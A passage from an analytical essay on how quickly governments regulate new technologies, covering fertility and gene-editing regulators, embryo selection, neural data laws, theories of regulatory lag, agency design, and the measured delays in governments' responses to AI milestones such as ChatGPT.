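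Software updates might also enhance people who already have implants. Companies need new FDA approval for changes that significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, including software changes. But if an update let a paralysed patient type faster than any healthy person, the patient would probably want it, and the FDA would have few grounds to refuse it as long as it was safe and did what the company promised.

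### Britain's fertility authority

Medicine has also led governments to found new regulators, and Britain did so much faster than the United States did for most industrial technologies. In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in England to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. The committee reported in July 1984, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008). The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (1990) became law on November 1 of that year and established the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The authority began regulating clinics in August 1991.

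The first binding law therefore came 12 years after the first birth, with a recognition lag of about four years and a response lag of eight. The UK government describes the act as the world's first regulatory framework for such treatments and for human embryo research. Peter Thompson, the authority's chief executive, points out in *The HFEA at 30* that Warnock had recommended a body independent of government, health authorities and research institutions. Parliament largely followed the recommendation, and the authority was an independent safety regulator from the start, with binding powers and no duty to promote fertility treatment.

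In 1985, between the report and the act, a bill to ban research on embryos won a large majority at its first important vote in the House of Commons, but it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body responded that year by setting up a voluntary licensing authority. Many scientists came to support a statutory regulator because a ban was a realistic alternative. Warnock's committee had also offered politicians a clear compromise, which the act adopted. Researchers could use embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

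Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibits anyone from creating or keeping an embryo outside the body without a licence. It bans some practices outright, such as placing a non-human embryo in a woman. Ministers can adjust parts of the system without a new act. In 2001, for example, regulations added to the permitted reasons for embryo research, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. Such detailed regulation can frustrate the people it covers. Around 2006, Alison Murdoch, a leading stem cell researcher, complained that government had regulated the work until it looked "like it's got barbed wire around it".

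### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Oversight of genetic engineering began even sooner, because the researchers asked for it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events in detail. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules on this research.

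At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer reported that a new enzyme made it easy to splice DNA from different organisms. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking it to study the hazards, and they published the letter. Berg then led a small committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory body, and the NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

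The scientists asked for restraint mainly because they feared an accident whose odds nobody could estimate. They also had reason to distrust their own laboratories, because many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson describes people sucking viral cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. The scientists' wish to remain in charge gave them another reason to act. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide how work could resume. On the last evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold them liable and suggested that the secretary of labour might have the final say over their safety rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

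The next morning nearly all of them agreed to a statement that experiments should resume with safeguards, though some should still wait; four or five people voted against it. The new NIH committee adopted the statement a day later as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, only about three years after the first reports of gene splicing in bacteria. It could move so fast because it paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to its grants without a new law. For the same reason, its guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money.

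*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) traces how Congress responded to this gap. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. His bill for a study commission passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. From then until the end of 1978, members introduced 14 different bills. Some would have required licences for research and punished violations with fines or prison. None became law, but Maryland, New York and several cities passed their own rules.

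Spivak and colleagues suggest that legislators may not have understood the science or been impressed by its promise, since researchers used it to make human insulin in 1978. The scientists' change of mind probably mattered more. By 1977 Berg and others had decided they had greatly overstated the danger, because the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories could hardly survive in people. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates at that year's conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's later bill. The existing guidelines also made a statute seem less urgent.

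Asilomar produced a real pause and is often cited as a model of self-restraint, but the field was small, most of the researchers were academics, and a few public bodies funded them. Rival companies with products to sell would find it much harder to stop together. The NIH committee lasted for decades and reviewed early gene therapy. The NIH then renamed it and widened its subject to new biotechnologies in general (NIH, 2019). After Jay Bhattacharya became NIH director in 2025, the panel's members learned that their latest meeting would be their last, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Congress had not made the panel's work on emerging technologies a permanent duty, so ending it needed no vote.

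### Fukuyama's proposed agency

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama argued for an American agency to regulate human biotechnology. As the Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* summarises his case, parents might one day choose embryos for intelligence or hair colour, so the law would have to separate therapy from enhancement. Fukuyama thought existing agencies' mandates were too narrow for this, and private money was paying for much of the research.

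Fukuyama also sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory group that President George W. Bush had created in 2001, and persuaded it to study the question. After 26 public sessions, the council published *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), which did not recommend any new institution. The members thought creating one would be premature because nobody knew how fertility techniques affected the health of the resulting children. They recommended a long-term study of those children, fuller reporting by clinics, better enforcement of professional guidelines, and a temporary ban on a few practices.

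Fukuyama and Franco Furger, a technology consultant, drew up their own plan, which Fukuyama presented in December 2004, according to the transcript of the President's Council on Bioethics' *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2004). An independent agency modelled on Britain's would put the well-being of children first. The plan would ban reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes, and the agency would regulate embryo testing, sex selection and research cloning. The plan would not ban enhancement, but it would favour therapy by making enhancement more expensive and requiring stronger proof of safety. This is unusual because officials could have treated the same procedure differently depending on its purpose, even where the risks were equal.

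Fukuyama argued against giving the job to the FDA because staff who had spent their careers judging safety would find it very hard to start judging ethics. He compared doing so to putting road haulage under the railway commission, which most experts came to regard as a mistake. He also worried about capture by the fertility industry and by campaigners on either side of the abortion debate. He therefore proposed that the president look for commissioners without ties to those groups, and that dozens of panels of ordinary citizens advise them.

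The council's members raised doubts. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, agreed that the country needed an agency but said that commissions had generally failed, while agencies with a single head had generally succeeded because everyone knew whom to blame. Fukuyama readily conceded the point. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, a philosopher, thought Congress and the courts should make decisions about human life. Fukuyama answered that the United States had already left those decisions to the market, since no federal law stopped a clinic from cloning a child. His reply is reasonable, but, as Gómez-Lobo pointed out, it supports passing a law as much as it supports creating an agency.

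Ronald Bailey objected to the whole idea in Reason's *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation*. He recalled that American states had forcibly sterilised some 66,000 people under eugenics laws, and he argued that officials should not decide what kinds of children people may have. He supported a ban on half-human, half-chimpanzee babies, but he wanted parents to be free to choose genes for stronger bodies and cleverer brains once doing so was safe. Bailey's history shows that reproductive regulators can do terrible harm, but it is less clearly a reason to oppose an agency that checks whether a procedure is safe for the child, who cannot consent to it.

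Politics kept Congress from creating a federal agency. In *Beyond Bioethics* (2006), published in The American Interest, Fukuyama announced the final report, which argued that most Americans held moderate views that organised groups drowned out. A year later Susannah Baruch of Johns Hopkins University replied that any bill about embryos would meet scrutiny from every side. A congressional committee on bioethics had collapsed in the 1980s for that reason. In a letter printed alongside hers, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2007) wrote that the chance for a federal agency had passed. President Obama let the council lapse in 2009. Canada did set up an agency on the British model under a 2004 law, but its Supreme Court struck down much of the law in 2010, and the government closed the agency two years later.

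Fukuyama had half expected this, writing in 2005 that serious legislation might have to wait for a scandal on the scale of thalidomide, the drug that caused thousands of birth defects. According to Bailey, he wanted the plan ready so that Congress could adopt it when such a scandal came.

### Heritable gene editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. The embryos had no disease to cure, so the experiment was arguably an attempt at enhancement. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting altered embryos but carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. From March 2021 the criminal code made it a specific offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up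 to seven years in prison in the worst cases. China thus had a binding law a little over two years after the announcement, and it extended existing law rather than founding an agency.

In December 2015, before the scandal, the US Congress added a clause to the yearly budget that stops the FDA from accepting any application for a trial in which researchers would deliberately create or modify an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without an application, so the clause works as a ban, but it does not outlaw editing embryos in a laboratory. Congress has kept renewing the clause, including in the 2026 budget, but it would lapse if one budget left it out. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later.

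Spivak and colleagues complained that the clause cut short a national discussion that had barely begun. The clause also stopped the FDA from considering mitochondrial donation, which prevents some inherited diseases by combining the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, legalised the technique in 2015, and the country's fertility authority approves each patient's case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Having a standing regulator allowed Britain to permit one heritable change while forbidding the rest, whereas Congress could only permit or forbid them all.

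Scientists had also tried to repeat Asilomar. *Trust in Science* notes that in both episodes, informal talks led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a large conference. The 2015 conference declared clinical use irresponsible for the time being, but He Jiankui went ahead three years later. A voluntary pause fails if a single laboratory ignores it, though the near-universal condemnation of He probably discouraged imitators. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million for research on heritable editing to prevent disease. It said it would not begin trials until it had shown the method was safe, but private investment makes another long pause less certain.

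### Embryo selection for intelligence

Choosing among embryos does not involve editing their DNA, so the American budget clause does not apply to it. During IVF, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. A company then adds up the tiny effects of many thousands of genetic variants into a score that predicts a trait. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began openly selling these scores, including scores for intelligence. The expected gain from choosing among a handful of embryos is a few IQ points, which is far from superhuman. The scores are less accurate for people of non-European ancestry.

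No federal agency has to approve these scores before a company sells them. The FDA tried to extend its oversight to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious inherited conditions that the fertility authority has accepted, and intelligence is not among them. By late 2025 some British patients were getting around this limit by asking their clinics for the raw genetic data and sending it to an American company for scoring, which the authority has little power to control because it is done abroad.

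Some supporters connect this work directly with the singularity. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, and decided that he was not clever enough to solve the problem. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes his hope that people selected for exceptional intelligence will succeed. Such children would need about twenty years to grow up. That would give a legislature plenty of time to regulate the clinics their parents use, but the children would not grow up in time to help with a takeoff in the next decade.

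### Neural data and UNESCO's recommendation

Headbands that record brain activity for meditation or games are usually sold without medical claims and pose little physical risk, so the FDA mostly does not review them. Lawmakers have regulated them through privacy law. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado became the first American state to protect neural data in April 2024, and California followed that September. Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026.

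The state laws differ in detail but generally treat neural data as sensitive information, which gives people more control over how companies collect and share it. In September 2025 three US senators proposed that the Federal Trade Commission study whether the country needed a national standard. The state laws came early by historical standards, while few people owned brain devices. They protect users' privacy but do not regulate how far a device may raise users' abilities.

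In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for safeguards for mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers. It also advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, because their brains are still developing. That advice comes close to a rule about enhancement itself, but the recommendation is not binding and UNESCO has no inspectors to enforce it.

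### Authority over enhancement as such

Neither the United States nor Britain has a public body whose main task is to oversee human enhancement. Both divide the work by product, with one office reviewing implants and another reviewing drugs. Britain also has a separate authority that licenses the use of embryos. The agency Fukuyama proposed would have filled only part of the gap, because it would have covered only reproduction and embryo research. The FDA would still have regulated memory drugs and brain implants.

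The World Anti-Doping Agency, which the Olympic movement and governments founded in 1999, comes closest to policing enhancement in general, though it works only in sport. It can prohibit a substance partly because the substance improves performance. It can do this because athletes accept testing as a condition of competing and everyone roughly agrees on what a fair race is. A state that tried to do the same for office workers would have neither advantage. It would also have to decide what level of ability was normal, which medical regulators now do one illness at a time.

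Emulated minds would fall outside nearly all of these arrangements. An emulated mind is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as they would. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Fukuyama, Furger and their critics argued about embryos and did not plan for emulations. The FDA might have a say over a scanner used on a living person, and the law on donated bodies would apply if the scan came after death. Once the model was running, there would be no patient for a medical regulator to protect. Officials would probably treat it as software, and any rules on advanced AI would apply to it before any rules on human enhancement did.

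## Theories of when governments create regulators

Fukuyama expected Congress to act only after a scandal, and the American steamboat and drug laws did follow disasters. But many disasters have not led to a new agency, and Britain created its fertility authority without a disaster. Scholars have therefore looked for more general reasons why governments are slow to regulate. Some argue that officials cannot yet know enough about a new technology, while others blame slow procedures or opposition from the people who would have to pay for regulation.

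### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become slow and expensive. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* (2016) explains that people can hardly anticipate a technology's effects until it is in wide use, which makes it hard to control. A government could redirect the technology cheaply in its early years, when few people depend on it, but later companies have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it.

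The dilemma implies that early AI rules will often aim at the wrong risks and that later ones will meet resistance from everyone who relies on the models. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Embryo selection for intelligence fits the dilemma even better, because parents cannot find out whether the scores worked until their children grow up, and by then the industry would have had two decades of customers.

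The dilemma is easy to overstate. Equitable Growth considers the contrast between emerging and mature technologies weaker than the words suggest, because regulators also change technologies that are already in use. American cars got catalytic converters in the 1970s, when most households already owned a car. Some early measures also need little foresight. A duty to report accidents costs companies fairly little and helps officials learn what the harms are. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies the dilemma to transformative AI and concludes that governments should build the capacity to govern it now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. The dilemma explains why regulation is hard at either stage, but it does not predict whether a government will try.

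### The case for waiting

Some legal scholars worry more about regulating too early. In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, Gervais (2010) calls technologies "inchoate" when they are far from complete and can evolve in ways that neither regulators nor markets control. He argues that the less complete a technology is, the more likely a rule is to fail. The rule may block development that would have brought large benefits, and officials will struggle to enforce it if it contradicts what users already consider acceptable. Gervais therefore wants governments to regulate inchoate technologies differently and probably less. He still thinks the best framework for them is the precautionary principle, under which officials guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete.

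Early rules can also favour whichever company helps to write them. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) describes how Starship Technologies, a maker of delivery robots, lobbied American states for permission to use the pavements. Five states passed similarly worded laws in 2017. Starship's robot weighed about 40 pounds, and a Wisconsin legislator apparently doubled that to set a limit of 80 pounds. A rival's robot weighed slightly more than 80 pounds, so it was too heavy for four of the five states. The legislators chose to limit weight because Starship's robot was light, rather than on evidence about what injures pedestrians.

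Chander also quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who observed that a policy of waiting assumes that someone can solve most problems later. That assumption is reasonable for delivery robots, which a city can order off the pavement, but much less reasonable for a harm that nobody can reverse.

### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modeled this problem mathematically in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They define a transformative technology as one that can spread to every sector of the economy and makes output grow faster. In their model, each sector uses either an old, safe technology or the new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, but nobody knows at the start whether it will. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable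 the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

An ideal planner, who cares only about average outcomes and discounts the future at a fixed rate, decides when each sector should switch. In simplified notation, and if the technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it once

N − O > p × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − h)]

O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g and h. The discount rate is r, the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck is p, and the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N, is d. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the risk multiplied by the loss. The loss is the old output that the sector can no longer return to, plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

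In the economists' example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming at all. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and leaves half the sectors using the technology stuck. These figures make p half a per cent a year at the start. The estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. If every sector adopted the technology at once, a disaster would trap half of them, so the planner lets in the least dangerous sectors first and the rest later, at an increasing pace as the estimate falls.

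Faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In an example with a discount rate of 4 per cent, suppose the technology causes permanent damage that starts at one unit a year. The present value of that damage is about 71 units if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year. At 3.8 per cent it is 500 units, because the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, since it soon outperforms the old one. But by the formula, in year 30 about 29 per cent of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology and only 14 per cent the faster-growing one.

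This result depends on several assumptions. If every sector could switch back, p would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth would speed up adoption. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. If people could discover the harms only through use, they would learn nothing by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trials in a few sectors might then make sense. The assumption that years without harm are evidence of safety is doubtful for an AI system that might become dangerous only above a certain level of ability.

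The model also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, since otherwise the benefits add up to infinity. A singularity would almost certainly break that condition. The result therefore applies to an economy that grows somewhat faster than today's, and an intelligence explosion would need a different model. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the economists stress how uncertain their inputs are.

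In the model, governments have reason to regulate because companies bear only part of the damage from the technology and so adopt it too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use AI. A separate tax for each sector could fix both problems, but officials would need to know a great deal about every sector. A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order. The economists' alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. An agency with licensing powers could run the sandbox.

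In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a government should impose the tightest controls at the start and loosen them as the years pass without a disaster. Real governments have tended to do the reverse, as Congress did with steamboats.

Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* models two competing lines of technology and finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. With liability, officials don't have to predict the harm. But liability deters a company less when the possible damage is greater than everything it owns, as it could be in a catastrophe caused by AI.

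### Whether law falls ever further behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that technology is speeding up while law, if anything, is slowing down. Legislatures are deadlocked, agencies need years to write rules, and courts are slower still. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it, fearing it might destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the machine and expected to take several years to decide the case. Marchant predicts that some technologies will be governed by obsolete rules and others by none. Both already happen in human enhancement. The FDA applies old medical categories to brain implants, and no federal agency approves embryo scores.

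CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Closing the “RegLag” Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, by the legal scholars John Bagby and Nizan Packin, lists more specific causes. Officials may lack the legal authority or expertise to act, agencies may compete for the job, and people may disagree about which form of regulation is best. A government can fix some of these problems in advance, for example by hiring experts before it knows what rules it wants.

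The historical record only partly supports Marchant's claim. Measured in years, the first national rules in the United States came sooner for most of the newer technologies. But a shorter wait can still leave a government further behind if the technology changes much faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, reported that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests of AI models, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses that rate to estimate how much the score would rise during three lags taken from governments' record on AI. The last column assumes instead that the rate starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year.

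| Regulatory lag | Points gained at a steady 14 a year | Points gained if the speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12 | 16 |
| 32 months | 37 | 108 |
| 62 months | 72 | 705 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. A lag of 32 months therefore covers about as much progress as the gap between those two models. If officials began work on a rule with a model like GPT-4 in mind, the rule would take effect when models were about as capable as Claude Fable 5.

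All of these figures are extrapolations. The steady rate rests on two years of data, and the doubling is only an assumption. The index measures performance on tests, and a 12-point gain may not increase danger equally at every level. Still, the comparison shows that acceleration would affect slower governments much more. It would increase the index's gain during a 10-month lag by about a third, but would make the gain during a 62-month lag nearly ten times as large. In a takeoff that lasted days, even the shortest lag in the table would be far too long, and only rules already in force could have any effect.

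### How governments could speed up

Governments can also change how quickly they respond to new technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis points out that agencies were a response to technological change. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, industry was changing too fast for legislators to follow, so they set general goals and left the details to specialists. McGinnis argued in *Comments on Draft 2013 Report to Congress*, submitted to the White House budget office, that agencies now needed a similar overhaul.

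McGinnis wanted governments to run experiments, for example by imposing a safety rule on some factories and not others. He also proposed prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. An agency could open one market on the number of accidents if it adopted a rule and another on the number if it did not. He conceded that companies with a stake in the decision might manipulate markets with few traders, and suggested subsidies and conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this.

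Neither method suits the worst risks of AI. An experiment on a few companies will not reveal a danger that appears once in a thousand trials, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Another of McGinnis's ideas seems more useful, which is that an agency could write rules whose requirements change when a specified technical advance occurs. A licensing rule might, for instance, require stricter tests of any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The tests would apply as soon as a model had that ability, however quickly it gained it. But specifying the right advance beforehand is difficult, which is the problem described in the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

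A regulator that already has the power to write rules can respond faster, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the flash crash. An AI agency with that power could avoid most of the wait for legislation. But a legislature must first pass the law that creates the agency, so delegation speeds up only later responses.

Regulators could also use AI to read incident reports or test new models as fast as companies release them. Bagby and Packin make the general case for this kind of technology, mainly in finance. They expect it to warn agencies of new activities earlier, but foresee high initial costs, security breaches, privacy objections, and opposition from people who see it as regulation by stealth. AI adds another problem, because the best tools may come from the companies under inspection, and a model used to check its own maker's products might share their faults.

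### Who gains and who pays

McGinnis also noted that governments find it hard to adopt measures whose costs fall on a few people and whose benefits are spread among many. James Q. Wilson, the political scientist who questioned Fukuyama's plan for a commission, had based a theory of regulation on this point in 1980. He argued that people will organise if they stand to gain or lose a lot, but mostly will not if they each have only a little at stake. He distinguished four kinds of politics, according to whether a policy's costs and its benefits were each concentrated or widely spread.

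If a few people gain and everyone else loses a little, the few usually get what they want, which Wilson called client politics. The delivery robot laws are a small example. If one organised group gains at another's expense, as farmers and merchants hoped to do at the expense of the railways, the two sides fight and the government may broker a compromise. If both gains and losses are widely spread, a measure can pass once most people think it worthwhile. If a few people lose and everyone else gains a little, one would expect no law. Such laws do sometimes pass, and Wilson attributed them to skilled campaigners who use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety.

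An independent safety regulator for advanced AI looks like the last combination. A handful of companies would bear the delays and lost sales, while the benefit, a somewhat lower risk of catastrophe, would be spread over everyone, including people not yet born. Wilson's theory therefore predicts a long wait, then a law passed quickly after a frightening event, if someone has a bill ready. It also predicts that rules on narrower questions will come sooner where the victims are organised. Authors and film studios, for example, have trade bodies and lawyers to pursue their complaints about AI and copyright.

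For human enhancement, the prediction depends on the product. Clinics and their customers can lobby over an embryo regulator, but the future children it would protect cannot. In the United States, the abortion dispute also brings in organised groups on both sides.

The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. It depends on what people believe they will gain or lose, and those beliefs can change in a month. It also treats the government mainly as a referee between private interests, which does not fit atomic energy. If officials saw superintelligence as a weapon, or as a threat to their own power, they might act long before the public demanded it.

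### Agencies created by presidents and by Congress

The obstacles Wilson describes are greatest in a legislature, where organised opponents have many chances to stop a bill. An American president can avoid much of this by creating an agency without Congress. In *Agencies by Presidential Design*, Howell and Lewis (2002) counted 425 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1995, excluding purely advisory bodies. Presidents and their appointees created 245 of them, or 58 per cent, without legislation.

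| How the agency began | Number | Average years it lasted | Share with fixed terms for its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | 180 | 17.6 | 31% |
| Order by a department or agency head | 172 | 12.1 | 0% |
| Executive order by the president | 43 | 8.8 | 0% |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 10% |

The averages understate how long agencies lasted because many still existed when the count stopped, so the figures are useful only for rough comparison. Reorganisation plans combined presidential and congressional action. The president proposed a change, and it took effect unless Congress objected. The Environmental Protection Agency was created this way in 1970. The Supreme Court ruled against that form of congressional veto in 1983, and the president's authority to submit such plans then lapsed.

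Howell and Lewis found that presidents created agencies on their own more often when members of Congress disagreed sharply, and during wars. They seem to have done so less often when the other party controlled Congress, probably because Congress could refuse to fund the new agency. A president who acts first still has an advantage, because existing agencies are hard to close. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961 over Republican objections. By the time Congress moved to authorize it in law, it had 362 staff in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries.

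For AI, this research suggests that a divided Congress and a sense of emergency would first lead to an office inside the White House or a department, with a head the president can dismiss. Such an office could open within weeks, but it would probably be weak because of the limits on executive orders. In 1941 President Roosevelt set up a committee against racial discrimination in the defence industries. It could investigate complaints but not prosecute anyone, and a bill to let it order employers to stop discriminating never got out of committee in Congress. Later presidents created stronger successors, but Congress did not establish a permanent commission until the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

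*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) estimates how long agencies last, allowing for those still running. Of 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 59 per cent had ended by the close of 1997. An ending often meant a merger or a major reorganisation, and in almost all cases another agency took over the work. Agencies founded by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive 15 years than those founded by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive 50. Regulatory agencies had a 48 per cent chance of reaching 50 years, against 25 per cent for other agencies. If transformative AI arrives within a decade or two, the 15-year figure is more relevant, and a statute's advantage over that period is fairly modest.

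Lewis's explanation is that Congress protects agencies whose policies it likes, and that an agency shielded from the president tends to stay closer to the views of Congress. He assumed this link because no measure of policy covers every agency. His results also bear on Wilson's warning to Fukuyama about commissions. Other things being equal, an agency with a single head was about three times as likely as a commission to survive 50 years. Commissions lasted much longer if their members had fixed terms and had to come from both parties, but presidents almost never put such limits on the agencies they created.

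## How fast governments have responded to AI, and the bodies they set up

Governments have mostly set up their AI bodies by executive decision, without waiting for a legislature, as American presidents have done with many agencies. Ministers or officials created the British, American, European and German bodies this way. Most of these opened quickly, but only the European one can give companies orders, and it waited two and a half years for that power. Binding rules came sooner in China, which already had a powerful internet regulator.

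### Measuring the lags

In 2026 one researcher tried to measure how long governments take to respond to advances in AI. The study measured the recognition lag and response lag for six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. It counted a binding rule from the day the rule took effect, and its observation period ended on December 31, 2025.

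Many of the 24 cases still had no binding rule on that day. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning that only the minimum length of the wait is known. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, demonstrated its abilities in November 2020. None of the four governments had a binding rule aimed at its biological risks by the end of 2025, so the lag is at least 61 months.

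Leaving out the unfinished cases would make slow governments look faster than they are, because only their quickest responses would be counted. The United States, for example, would look faster than the EU, because its completed cases include self-driving vehicles, at 24 months. A median can be calculated despite unfinished cases as long as about half the cases have ended, because it depends only on the middle of the list. Too few had ended in the United States and Britain to calculate a median for either.

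| Jurisdiction | Median lag, each milestone counted separately | Median lag, related milestones merged |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months | 31 months |
| European Union | 32.1 to 62.2 months | At least 62 months |
| United States | Not reached | Not reached |
| Britain | Not reached | Not reached |

The two columns differ because one law can cover several milestones. China's rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, took effect on August 15, 2023. That was 8.5 months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and 5 months after it released GPT-4, a more capable model. Counting these milestones separately gives two short lags, although the government acted only once. Merging them removes the short lags and triples the Chinese median. The separate figures are a better guide to how long a new model goes without any rule that covers it, and the merged figures to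 how long a government takes to act on a new kind of technology.

Both figures in the European range also seem to be based on one date, August 2, 2025, when the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. That was 32 months after ChatGPT's release and 62 months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an earlier language model.

The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, so the researcher gives the EU a recognition lag of minus 19 months for ChatGPT. Adding the response lag of 51 months gives a total of 32 months. The negative recognition lag is generous to the EU, because the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models. Legislators added those only after ChatGPT became popular.

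Even 62 months is far shorter than the 23 years the United States took to regulate aviation, but the comparison depends heavily on where the count starts. The American figure of 24 months for self-driving vehicles, for instance, must start from a milestone long after the desert race of 2005. The researcher found no direct regulatory response to AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current wave of AI in 2012. The EU took about 13 years to regulate AI if the count starts with AlexNet. If it starts with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems, the EU took almost 70 years, longer than Congress took to regulate steamboats. The short lags measure how quickly governments responded to particular products after decades of research on the technology behind them.

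### The responses to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The table counts the days from then to the main official responses.

| Response | Date | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | March 30, 2023 | 120 |
| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | April 11, 2023 | 132 |
| China's final rules take effect | August 15, 2023 | 258 |
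| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | 334 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | December 8, 2023 | 373 |
| The act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2, 2025 | 976 |
| The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 1,341 |

The researcher put the Chinese draft at about 170 days, but its official date makes the interval 132.

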